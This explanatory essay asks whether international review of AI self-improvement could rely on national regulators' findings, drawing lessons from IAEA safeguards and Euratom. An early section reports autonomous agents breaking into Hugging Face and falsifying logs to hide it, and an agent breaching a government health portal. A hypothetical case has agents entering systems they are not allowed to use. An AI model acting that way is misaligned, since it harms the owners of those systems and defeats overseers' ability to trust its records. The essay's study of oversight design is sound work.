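# Whether international review of AI self-improvement can rely on national regulators' findings

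## What is being approved, and who makes findings on it today?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work. No treaty restricts it. If states agreed to allow it only with approval, most of the examining would probably fall to national regulators, which are public bodies that examine the AI developers in their own country and have legal power over them. An international reviewer, set up by several states to judge whether approvals meet an agreed standard, would then have to decide how far to rely on those regulators' findings. Whether it could rely on them, especially when the states are rivals, depends first on what exactly a regulator would be approving and whether any regulator approves it now.

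Building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) involves writing training code, assembling data, running small experiments to find out which ideas deserve a large run, launching the large run and testing the result. Language models already do part of this work, especially the coding. Self-improvement becomes a cycle when a model does nearly all of it, because the resulting model can take over the same work and may do it better. People disagree about how fast this cycle would go, since experiments need chips and time, and a quicker researcher does not make a training run finish sooner. In the more ordinary case, a company's current model builds its next one, rather than rewriting itself, and does so in the company's own data centres before anyone outside has seen either model. This is a problem for regulators because most AI rules apply to products that people can buy or use.

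Other states have a stake in such work because a failure of control might affect them too. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US broadcaster Voice of America, describes two incidents that suggest how far the effects could spread. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident involved AI self-improvement, but in both a developer's agents got into other people's systems, including a foreign government's. A more capable successor, built with few people watching, could do the same with worse results.

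The United States and China also fear falling behind. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. An approval by either country's regulator is therefore both a safety decision and permission to pull ahead. A government that worries about losing control of AI wants the other side's regulator to be strict, but because it also worries about the race, it will suspect that regulator of going easy on a national champion. The other side, in turn, will treat its questions as an attempt to slow the project down or learn how it works.

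Scientists proposed an early wording for a limit in March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed five red lines, one of which rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities, so a model that builds its successor is covered even if it never changes its own code.

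The "and" in that phrase may be stricter than the signatories meant. On a literal reading, even a fully approved project crosses the line if no person helps with the work, as would be the case with fully automated AI self-improvement.

The bigger gap is that the signatories did not say whose approval counts. Explicit human approval could come from a minister, a chief executive, or an engineer who clicks "accept" on a change that a model proposes. A company could therefore meet the condition without any outsider knowing that the project exists. Elsewhere in the statement, the signatories proposed an international audit of domestic rules, but they did not tie it to the approval of any particular project. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* partly fills the gap. Under its proposal, a developer would have to show its own country's authorities that no system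 it builds or releases will breach the red lines. This gives the judgement to public authorities and covers work before release. It settles who approves within a country, but not how another country should treat that approval.

### One approval, seen from another country

In a hypothetical case, a developer in State A wants its current model to run the research for its next one over three months, with staff reading a weekly summary. State A's regulator has the company test the model's agents on 500 monitored tasks. In four of them, the agents access systems they aren't allowed to use, and the monitor catches all four. The regulator records these results and approves the project on the condition that the monitor stays on. State B, whose leading developer is a few months behind, receives the regulator's records and must decide which of the findings to believe.

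The papers contain findings and an approval. A finding is a regulator's statement of fact about a project, such as that a test of 500 tasks produced four violations, all of which were caught. An approval is the regulator's decision, based on its findings, that the project may go ahead. B can accept the findings and reject the approval. Four violations in 500 tasks is a rate of 0.8%, which would produce about 400 violations if the real project involves 50,000 tasks. A's regulator might find that tolerable with a good monitor running, while B's officials might believe every number in the file and still call the decision reckless. But if B disbelieves the findings, the approval gives it no reassurance.

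Few countries can examine every drug from scratch, so medicines regulators have had to work out how to use each other's findings. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines terms for these arrangements in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). Reliance, in the WHO definition as presented in Sillo's (2024) slides for device regulators, means that an authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments" from elsewhere. The authority still makes its own decision and answers for it. Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision as if it were one's own, and the WHO guidance calls for evidence beforehand that the other regulator's requirements are good enough to satisfy one's own. Delegation goes further, because the authority hands the examination to someone else and draws no conclusion itself.

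If B relies on A's findings, its officials read the file, give the test results weight, perhaps ask for more, and write their own conclusion, which may well be to refuse. If B recognises A's approval, that approval counts as B's own, and B has in effect adopted A's view of how much risk is tolerable, including risk to B's population. If B delegates, it has no say over the project. An international reviewer has the same options, except that it must take a position on both A's and B's papers. Reliance looks like the only option that rivals could plausibly start with, because B can believe a fact about a test without trusting A's judgement about what to do next, though it still needs some grounds for believing the fact.

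Reliance serves a different purpose in medicine. The WHO recommends it as a way to save scarce expertise, so that a national authority can spend its time on work that nobody else can do for it, such as watching for side effects and overseeing local manufacturers. The importing state can also keep the drug out. A's project stays in A's data centres, so it can continue even if B rejects the approval, unless an agreement attaches a consequence to the rejection.

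### What public bodies can examine or forbid

In the case so far, we have assumed that A has a regulator with the power to refuse approval. The table shows how close existing bodies are to having that power, as of December 2026.

| Body | Legal power | Models used only inside a company | Approves AI self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test general-purpose models; the Commission can order restriction or withdrawal and impose fines | Mostly outside the AI Act, with an unclear edge | No |
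| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None over developers; tests by agreement | Whatever a company offers | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers; tests by agreement | Whatever a company offers | No |
| California | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No right to test; developers send summaries of their own assessments | No |
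| New York | Similar duties, in force from 1 January 2027 | Relies on what developers report | No |
| China (Cyberspace Administration and other authorities) | Security assessment and filing before certain AI services open to the public; can order services to stop | 2023 rules on generative AI exempt development that stays off the public market | Not under its published AI rules |

Every entry in the last column is "no", though the entry for China can cover only published rules. Illinois legislators have also taken up rules for frontier developers, but a duty to publish, report or undergo an audit doesn't require developers to ask permission. B and an international reviewer therefore have no approval of AI self-improvement to rely on yet.

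On paper, the EU comes closest to having a regulator that makes findings on AI self-improvement. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its powers to evaluate a model extend to the source code. But the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided that use does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model used to design the company's next commercial model is essential to a product. Even if the Act does cover such a model, the AI Office could investigate and object, but the company would not need its consent before starting.

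California's SB 53 of 2025 is unusual in explicitly covering internal use. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets out of the developer's control, and must send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the invented case, a Californian A would therefore learn something about the project from the developer. The developer's summary is evidence, but it is not a finding in the sense above, because no public official has tested anything.

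Most of the people in government who test frontier models work at the two institutes, CAISI in the US Department of Commerce and the AI Security Institute in Britain's technology ministry. Their evaluation reports are probably the closest existing match to what B would want to read. But neither institute can compel a company to open a model or stop a project, and a company that dislikes their questions can stop cooperating. The power to act on findings is mostly held by other bodies, such as the American states and China's authorities. The AI Office has some of both the skill to make findings and the power to act on them, for models that reach the market.

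US federal policy has not moved towards closing that gap by law. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, then signed an order on 2 June 2026 that brought back pre-release review of certain frontier models. The new review is voluntary, and because it applies before release, it leaves out models that a company keeps internal and uses to develop their successors.

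China's practice is harder to assess from outside. Its generative AI rules require some developers to go through officials before launching a public service, which is closer to an approval than anything in the table's American or British rows. But the rules are aimed at services that can sway public opinion, and their exemption for development excludes most research. Chinese authorities can influence companies in other ways, so the lack of a published procedure is weak evidence that officials never sign off on research projects. Without a published procedure, however, a foreign government would have no stated standard for interpreting such a decision.

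### What the White House accord adds

In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It does not create a regulator or a licence.

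The companies committed to four layers of control, described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Technical controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

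Some of the accord's wording covers more than a check before release. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and make sure that the models do not break into technical systems. An audit on those terms could include a model that the company never releases. In the same passage, the signatories name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, but not AI self-improvement.

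The weak point for a state in B's position is that the company's auditor reports to the company's board, and no public authority has to see the result. Business Standard notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things. The audits could still help a future regulator, which would find it much easier to demand existing records than to have companies start keeping them. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

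On 3 December 2026 officials met the signatories (the White House now listed SpaceX rather than xAI). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that came out of the meeting. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met. Audit results under these terms are unlikely before 2027.

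### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two states that matter most for the invented case, have begun to talk about AI. They held their first AI dialogue before the summit of late September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported it in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. After the summit, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

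*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, includes both official statements. They agree on substance but differ on the dialogue's name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the US statement and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Both give its purpose as to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither passage commits a government to examine a project or to tell the other what it found.

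Expectations rose a little before the November round. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have helped a reviewer, because if A and B test in similar ways, B can at least tell what a number in A's file means. The plan again concerned models headed for release.

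Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day in Washington Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply in each country. The one specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific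 limits on military systems, according to the Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death").

These accounts describe no separate session of the dialogue and mention neither an exchange of testing methods nor an understanding on AI self-improvement. The publicly known results from November are a promise of guardrails and an oral understanding about military decisions, which the American side described in more detail than the Chinese side did. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

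The incident channel may be the more practical piece. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by VOA, divides the incidents it might handle into deliberate attacks using AI and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. The second group would include a self-improvement project that went wrong, but B would hear about it only afterwards, and only if A chose to call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. McGuire suspects that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

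## How does the IAEA use a state's findings without depending on them?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, has worked with national findings for more than fifty years. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and they let the IAEA check that the uranium and plutonium in their civilian plants stay in civilian use. These checks are called safeguards. The IAEA has too few inspectors to count everything, so each country keeps its own accounts and the IAEA checks them. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent over 14,000 days in the field over the past year, at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* ("The International Atomic Energy Agency"). That averages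 about ten days per location.

The rules come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each country signs its own version, with much the same text. These versions are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and the country can't choose which plants to include.

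### How the state and the IAEA divide the work

Paragraph 7 requires each state to set up a state system of accounting and control, the national arrangements for measuring, recording and reporting its nuclear material. The IAEA must then verify the "findings of the State's system", which are mostly quantities, such as 109 kg of plutonium in a particular store. Under the same paragraph, this verification must include the IAEA's own independent measurements and observations.

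The IAEA can verify independently and still meet paragraph 31, which requires it to make full use of the state system and avoid unnecessary duplication. The plant's operator measures all the material, and the state system collects and reports the results. The IAEA treats the report as a list of what should be in the plant, picks a sample of the items and measures those again. In the medicines regulators' terms, this is reliance rather than recognition. The IAEA doesn't have to compile the list, but it still reaches an independent conclusion that it can support with evidence it has gathered itself.

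Before any nuclear material arrives, the state sends the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The state and the IAEA divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough that the operator can measure all the material going in or out. The state reports these movements every month and sends a full balance after each physical count.

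Under paragraph 74, inspectors may then read the plant's records, measure the material, test the operator's instruments, and use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved something between visits. Under paragraph 75, they may also watch the operator take samples and may keep duplicates for analysis. This closes a loophole, because an accurate laboratory result means little if the operator chose which container the sample came from.

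The quality of the state system affects how much the IAEA inspects. Under paragraph 81(b), the IAEA considers how far the plant operators are "functionally independent" of the state system, how promptly the state reports, how well its reports agree with the IAEA's own results, and how much material is unaccounted for. The last two depend on checks the IAEA has already made. A state therefore earns lighter inspection by passing earlier inspections, and a new or secretive state can't get it by claiming that its own system is excellent.

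The amount of material sets a ceiling on routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, paragraph 80 allows up to 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the kilograms of plutonium the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is larger. A plant that processes 1,600 kg could receive up to 1,200 inspector-days. The ceiling is never below 450 days, even for small plants. A good state system lets the IAEA stay further below the ceiling. The model agreement doesn't set a minimum, but the IAEA would break paragraph 7 if it stopped measuring altogether.

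In the hypothetical case, State A would have difficulty meeting the criterion of functional independence. Its regulator had the company run the 500 tests of its own agents, so the party with the most to gain from approval produced the evidence. Under the IAEA's criteria, that would be a reason for an international reviewer to check more.

The state also gets protections, some of which rivals in AI would probably insist on. It can reject individual inspectors, send officials to accompany them, and keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where the IAEA can read them but not take them away. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in the plant. Paragraph 5 bars the IAEA from passing what it learns to other states, except for what its Board of Governors needs to know. But the Board has 35 member countries, so information that reaches it can also reach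 a rival.

### What a material balance can and cannot catch

Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. The "book inventory" is the amount that should be there: the stock at the last count, plus what came in, minus what went out. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the book inventory and the amount measured.

The table gives invented figures for a plant that handles plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount that someone might be able to make into a bomb, so a thief would want at least that much.

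| Kilograms of plutonium | Nothing taken | 8 kg taken | 8 kg taken, receipts falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded receipts | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Recorded shipments | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Book inventory | 110 | 110 | 102 |
| Measured closing stock | 109 | 101 | 101 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Even the honest plant is missing 1 kg, because no one can perfectly measure the plutonium in powders, liquids and scrap. If each of the four measured amounts has a typical error of 0.5%, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the MUF is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.55²), or about 0.8 kg. A 1 kg shortfall is therefore unremarkable, but a 9 kg shortfall is more than ten times the typical error and would need explaining.

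Accounting is less able to detect missing material at a bigger plant. If 1,600 kg came in over the year and 1,590 kg went out, each measured to within the same 0.5%, the typical error in the MUF would grow to about 11 kg. Someone could take enough for a bomb without the balance looking unusual. Operators can reduce the problem by taking stock more often, and inspectors can use seals and cameras, which don't depend on weighing anything. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complements. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area gives the MUF and its limits of accuracy, so readers can see how much material the measurements might have missed.

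In the last column, 60 kg arrived, but the operator took 8 kg and recorded receipts of only 52 kg. The books balance as well as they do for the honest plant, so a reviewer who only rechecked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. To catch the lie, someone has to compare the entry with evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as the sending plant's record of what it shipped. If the same government controls both plants and is part of the scheme, even that record may be false, and the IAEA needs to measure the delivery itself.

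State B could make the same mistake with State A's file. It might confirm that four violations in 500 tasks is 0.8%, and that every violation has a matching entry in the monitor's log, without learning whether the company had left out an earlier test run that went badly.

### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the next month the government declared its nuclear material. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant and had them analysed abroad.

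The analysis estimated when the plutonium had been chemically separated. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives an approximate date. The samples pointed to several separations over several years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation, which suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA could not say how much more, but it now had its own evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

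The IAEA then asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Special inspections, under paragraphs 73 and 77, go beyond the agreed strategic points, but inspectors need the state's agreement to enter. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The next month, the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The independent samples had exposed the false declaration, but they did not get inspectors into the two sites.

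In Iraq before 1991, by contrast, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

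An inspector can check a declaration for correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and completeness (whether the state declared everything). North Korea's declaration was incorrect, while Iraq's was incomplete in a way that better weighing of the declared fuel would not have revealed. A government planning to cheat may prefer a secret site, since taking material from a declared plant risks setting off an alarm.

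The model agreement covered undeclared material, because paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. But its inspectors had few practical ways of looking for material that a state had not declared. State B would be in a similar position if A's regulator sent it a flawless file on one project while the same company ran a second project in another data centre. The regulator might not know about the second project either.

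### The Additional Protocol and its critics

The IAEA's Board fixed some problems quickly. In 1992 it confirmed that special inspections could cover places a state had not declared, and it asked states to report new plants earlier. States normally had to send a plant's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The changed rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires them to start sending information as soon as they decide to build.

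The larger change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in 1997 and that states can choose to add to their existing agreements. A state with a protocol in force must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, and some locations elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two hours'. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to clean away. A state can still protect commercial secrets through "managed access", for instance by covering equipment or switching off screens.

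More than 140 states have a protocol in force. Some of the holdouts object on principle. Brazil has argued that countries without nuclear weapons shouldn't take on new duties while those that have them are slow to disarm. It also wants to protect its own enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Egypt has objected to accepting more inspection while Israel stays outside the NPT. Both objections are about who has to submit to the protocol rather than whether it works, and deciding who has to submit would be at least as hard in AI.

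The IAEA also began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts compare a state's declarations with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments, then decide where inspectors should look hardest. If a state has both agreements in force and the analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce some routine inspections.

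Between 2012 and 2014, Russia led complaints about this approach at the IAEA, and several other countries shared its concerns. They worried that inspectors would treat similar states differently on subjective grounds, and that foreign intelligence services could feed the inspectors false or slanted information. The IAEA's secretariat responded by explaining its methods at greater length and assuring the countries that safeguards would stay within the existing legal agreements.

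The complaint about intelligence is serious when states are rivals. If American intelligence told an international reviewer that a Chinese laboratory was hiding a project, China would have good reason to doubt the source, and vice versa. But a reviewer that refused all such tips would struggle to find hidden projects. The IAEA suspected the North Korean waste sites partly because of American satellite photographs. The best compromise is probably the one used there, in which inspectors use the tip to decide where to request access, but reach a conclusion only after collecting evidence themselves.

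### Iran: what happens when the IAEA cannot verify

When verification breaks down, the Board can call on a state under paragraph 18 to take an "essential and urgent" step without delay, even while the state and the IAEA are still disputing it. Under paragraph 19, the Board can find that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, and can then report the state to the Security Council. It can also cut off technical help or suspend the state's rights as a member of the IAEA.

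Under paragraph 19, the Board doesn't have to prove that anyone diverted nuclear material, so a state that keeps inspectors out cannot avoid the finding merely because there is no evidence of diversion. The Board must first give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it, but the state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

In the current case, Iran, the Board adopted a resolution on 12 June 2025 that drew on both paragraphs. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Iran had also stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the IAEA could no longer give credible assurance that Iran had declared everything else.

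Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement signed in Cairo that September was meant to restart inspections, but Iran ended it in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026.

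Until then the IAEA had known a lot about Iran's declared stock. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, according to the Reuters report *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* in The Straits Times. Those figures date from June 2025. Satellite images in early 2026 showed vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but they couldn't show whether the uranium was still inside.

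The Board was slow to use its power to report Iran to the Security Council. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Board repeatedly put off the report to give Iran time to change course, although the four governments considered it mandatory under the IAEA's statute. The Board voted for the report on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against. The resolution also called on Iran to take the steps needed for the IAEA to establish that Iran's declarations were correct and complete, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

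The report may have little effect. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and later imposed several rounds of sanctions, as Davenport and Rostampour recall in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). They think action is unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose the Board's decision and can veto any Council action that follows.

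As of early December 2026, inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA wrote in a 13 November report that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It also did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to an Associated Press report relayed by JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium at the bombed sites about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* ("Grossi"). He wants inspectors to return step by step, while Iran wants a wider political agreement first. At the end of November, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation,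 Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand to inspect the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, in a note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* ("Iran"). INFCIRC/153 has no section on war, although paragraph 76 lets the two sides arrange temporary limits on access in unusual circumstances. Bombed enrichment plants are dangerous, but that doesn't explain why Iran now keeps inspectors out of most of the facilities that escaped damage in June 2025. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran granted periodic access to undamaged sites after those attacks. But in June 2026, the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected, and inspectors had access only to those at Bushehr during the months its report covered.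 The non-compliance finding also predates the attacks.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also said that the request to inspect damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He offered no evidence in that account, but a state doesn't need proof to fear that inspectors will help an enemy choose targets. American or Chinese officials could have the same fear about letting foreigners into a data centre, especially if they expected sabotage. Strict confidentiality rules might not reassure them.

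### The states that do not have to submit

The main limit of the nuclear precedent is that it binds the wrong states for reviewing AI self-improvement. The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. It requires only its other members to accept comprehensive safeguards. The five have made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, under which they offer some civilian facilities for inspection and the IAEA chooses a few to visit. They can withdraw facilities they have offered, and the agreements never cover their weapons programmes.

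The voluntary agreements were partly a concession to countries like West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspection would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. Inspectors can gain experience at an American or Chinese plant, and may confirm that particular material is where it is recorded as being. They cannot conclude that either country has declared everything, because neither has promised to. Both countries have an Additional Protocol in force, but each has kept far more control over what it covers than an ordinary member has. For example, the American protocol allows the government to exclude anything it considers important to national security.

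The United States and China are also the leading AI states. If they treated AI review as they treat nuclear safeguards, each would let a reviewer examine some projects and withhold those it cared about most, which might well include AI self-improvement. Even NPT members without nuclear weapons can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, and paragraph 14 does not let the IAEA approve the activity or see classified information about it. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a government remove a project from review by transferring it to the defence ministry.

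The problem extends to enforcement, because the five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. Iran relies on other states to block a resolution against it, but the United States or China could veto one itself.

Neither country has ever let the IAEA check its most important nuclear work as the agency does in Japan or Brazil. The IAEA's methods show how a reviewer could use State A's findings and still reach its own conclusion, but they have been tested mainly on states that had agreed not to have the most dangerous technology. European countries went further and set up a joint inspectorate, Euratom, which shares the work with the IAEA. Its members have included two states with nuclear weapons, France and, for many years, Britain.

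## Can an inspectorate run by the inspected states share the work?

Six countries (Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957, mainly to share the high cost of developing nuclear power. Euratom has its own inspectors, who work for the European Commission and check that civilian nuclear material is used only as declared. Material for defence is exempt. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) explains that the same rules apply to members with and without nuclear weapons, so Euratom can inspect French civilian plants just as it can German ones.

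When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Euratom's five founding members without nuclear weapons faced inspections by the IAEA in addition to Euratom's. They signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Euratom and the IAEA signed one in 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Under it, Euratom acts as the state system of accounting and control for all these countries, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings.

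Euratom is more independent than an ordinary state system, because no single government controls it. A German company that wanted to hide something would have to deceive inspectors who don't answer to Germany. But a government outside Europe could still see it as a group of friendly states inspecting themselves.

### Two inspectors for one job

At first, the IAEA dealt with this doubt by sending its own inspectors along. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes two arrangements. Under the "observation regime", IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors do the work. In "joint teams", inspectors from both agencies worked together. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were both managers in the IAEA's inspection department, so they knew the arrangements well but also had a reason to present the reform that followed as a success.

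Neither arrangement saved much labour, because watching another inspector weigh a drum takes as long as weighing it oneself. Fuel factories took up 60% of the two bodies' effort. The IAEA spent 450 person-days a year at one factory making ordinary uranium fuel (a person-day is one inspector at a plant for a day). It spent about 650 and 400 at two factories making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium.

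The IAEA and Euratom also duplicated laboratory analysis and equipment development. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many. Each sent its samples to its own laboratory, although Thorstensen and Chitumbo think half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video systems to watch the same sort of plant.

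### The New Partnership Approach

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, and Euratom's commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach, which committed the two bodies to plan inspections together, use the same methods and instruments, share laboratories, and replace inspectors with equipment where they could. The main rule at the plant was "one job, one person", so if a Euratom inspector weighed a drum, the IAEA did not send someone to weigh it again or watch.

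On its own, this rule would make the IAEA rely on Euratom for the weight. The two bodies therefore added quality controls so that each could reach its own conclusion. For instance, an IAEA inspector might reweigh, without warning, a few of the drums that a Euratom colleague had weighed. The IAEA would then have its own evidence about those drums and about the quality of Euratom's work.

Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that its member countries would accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". His main condition was that the IAEA have access to all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions. Medicines regulators would call the arrangement he accepted reliance, not delegation. He was also thinking of countries outside Europe. Japan, for example, would have had good reason to complain if the IAEA inspected Japanese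 plants itself but let Europeans inspect their own.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's effort before and after the change.

| Where | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| All plants in the countries concerned | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide factory | About 650 | 330 |
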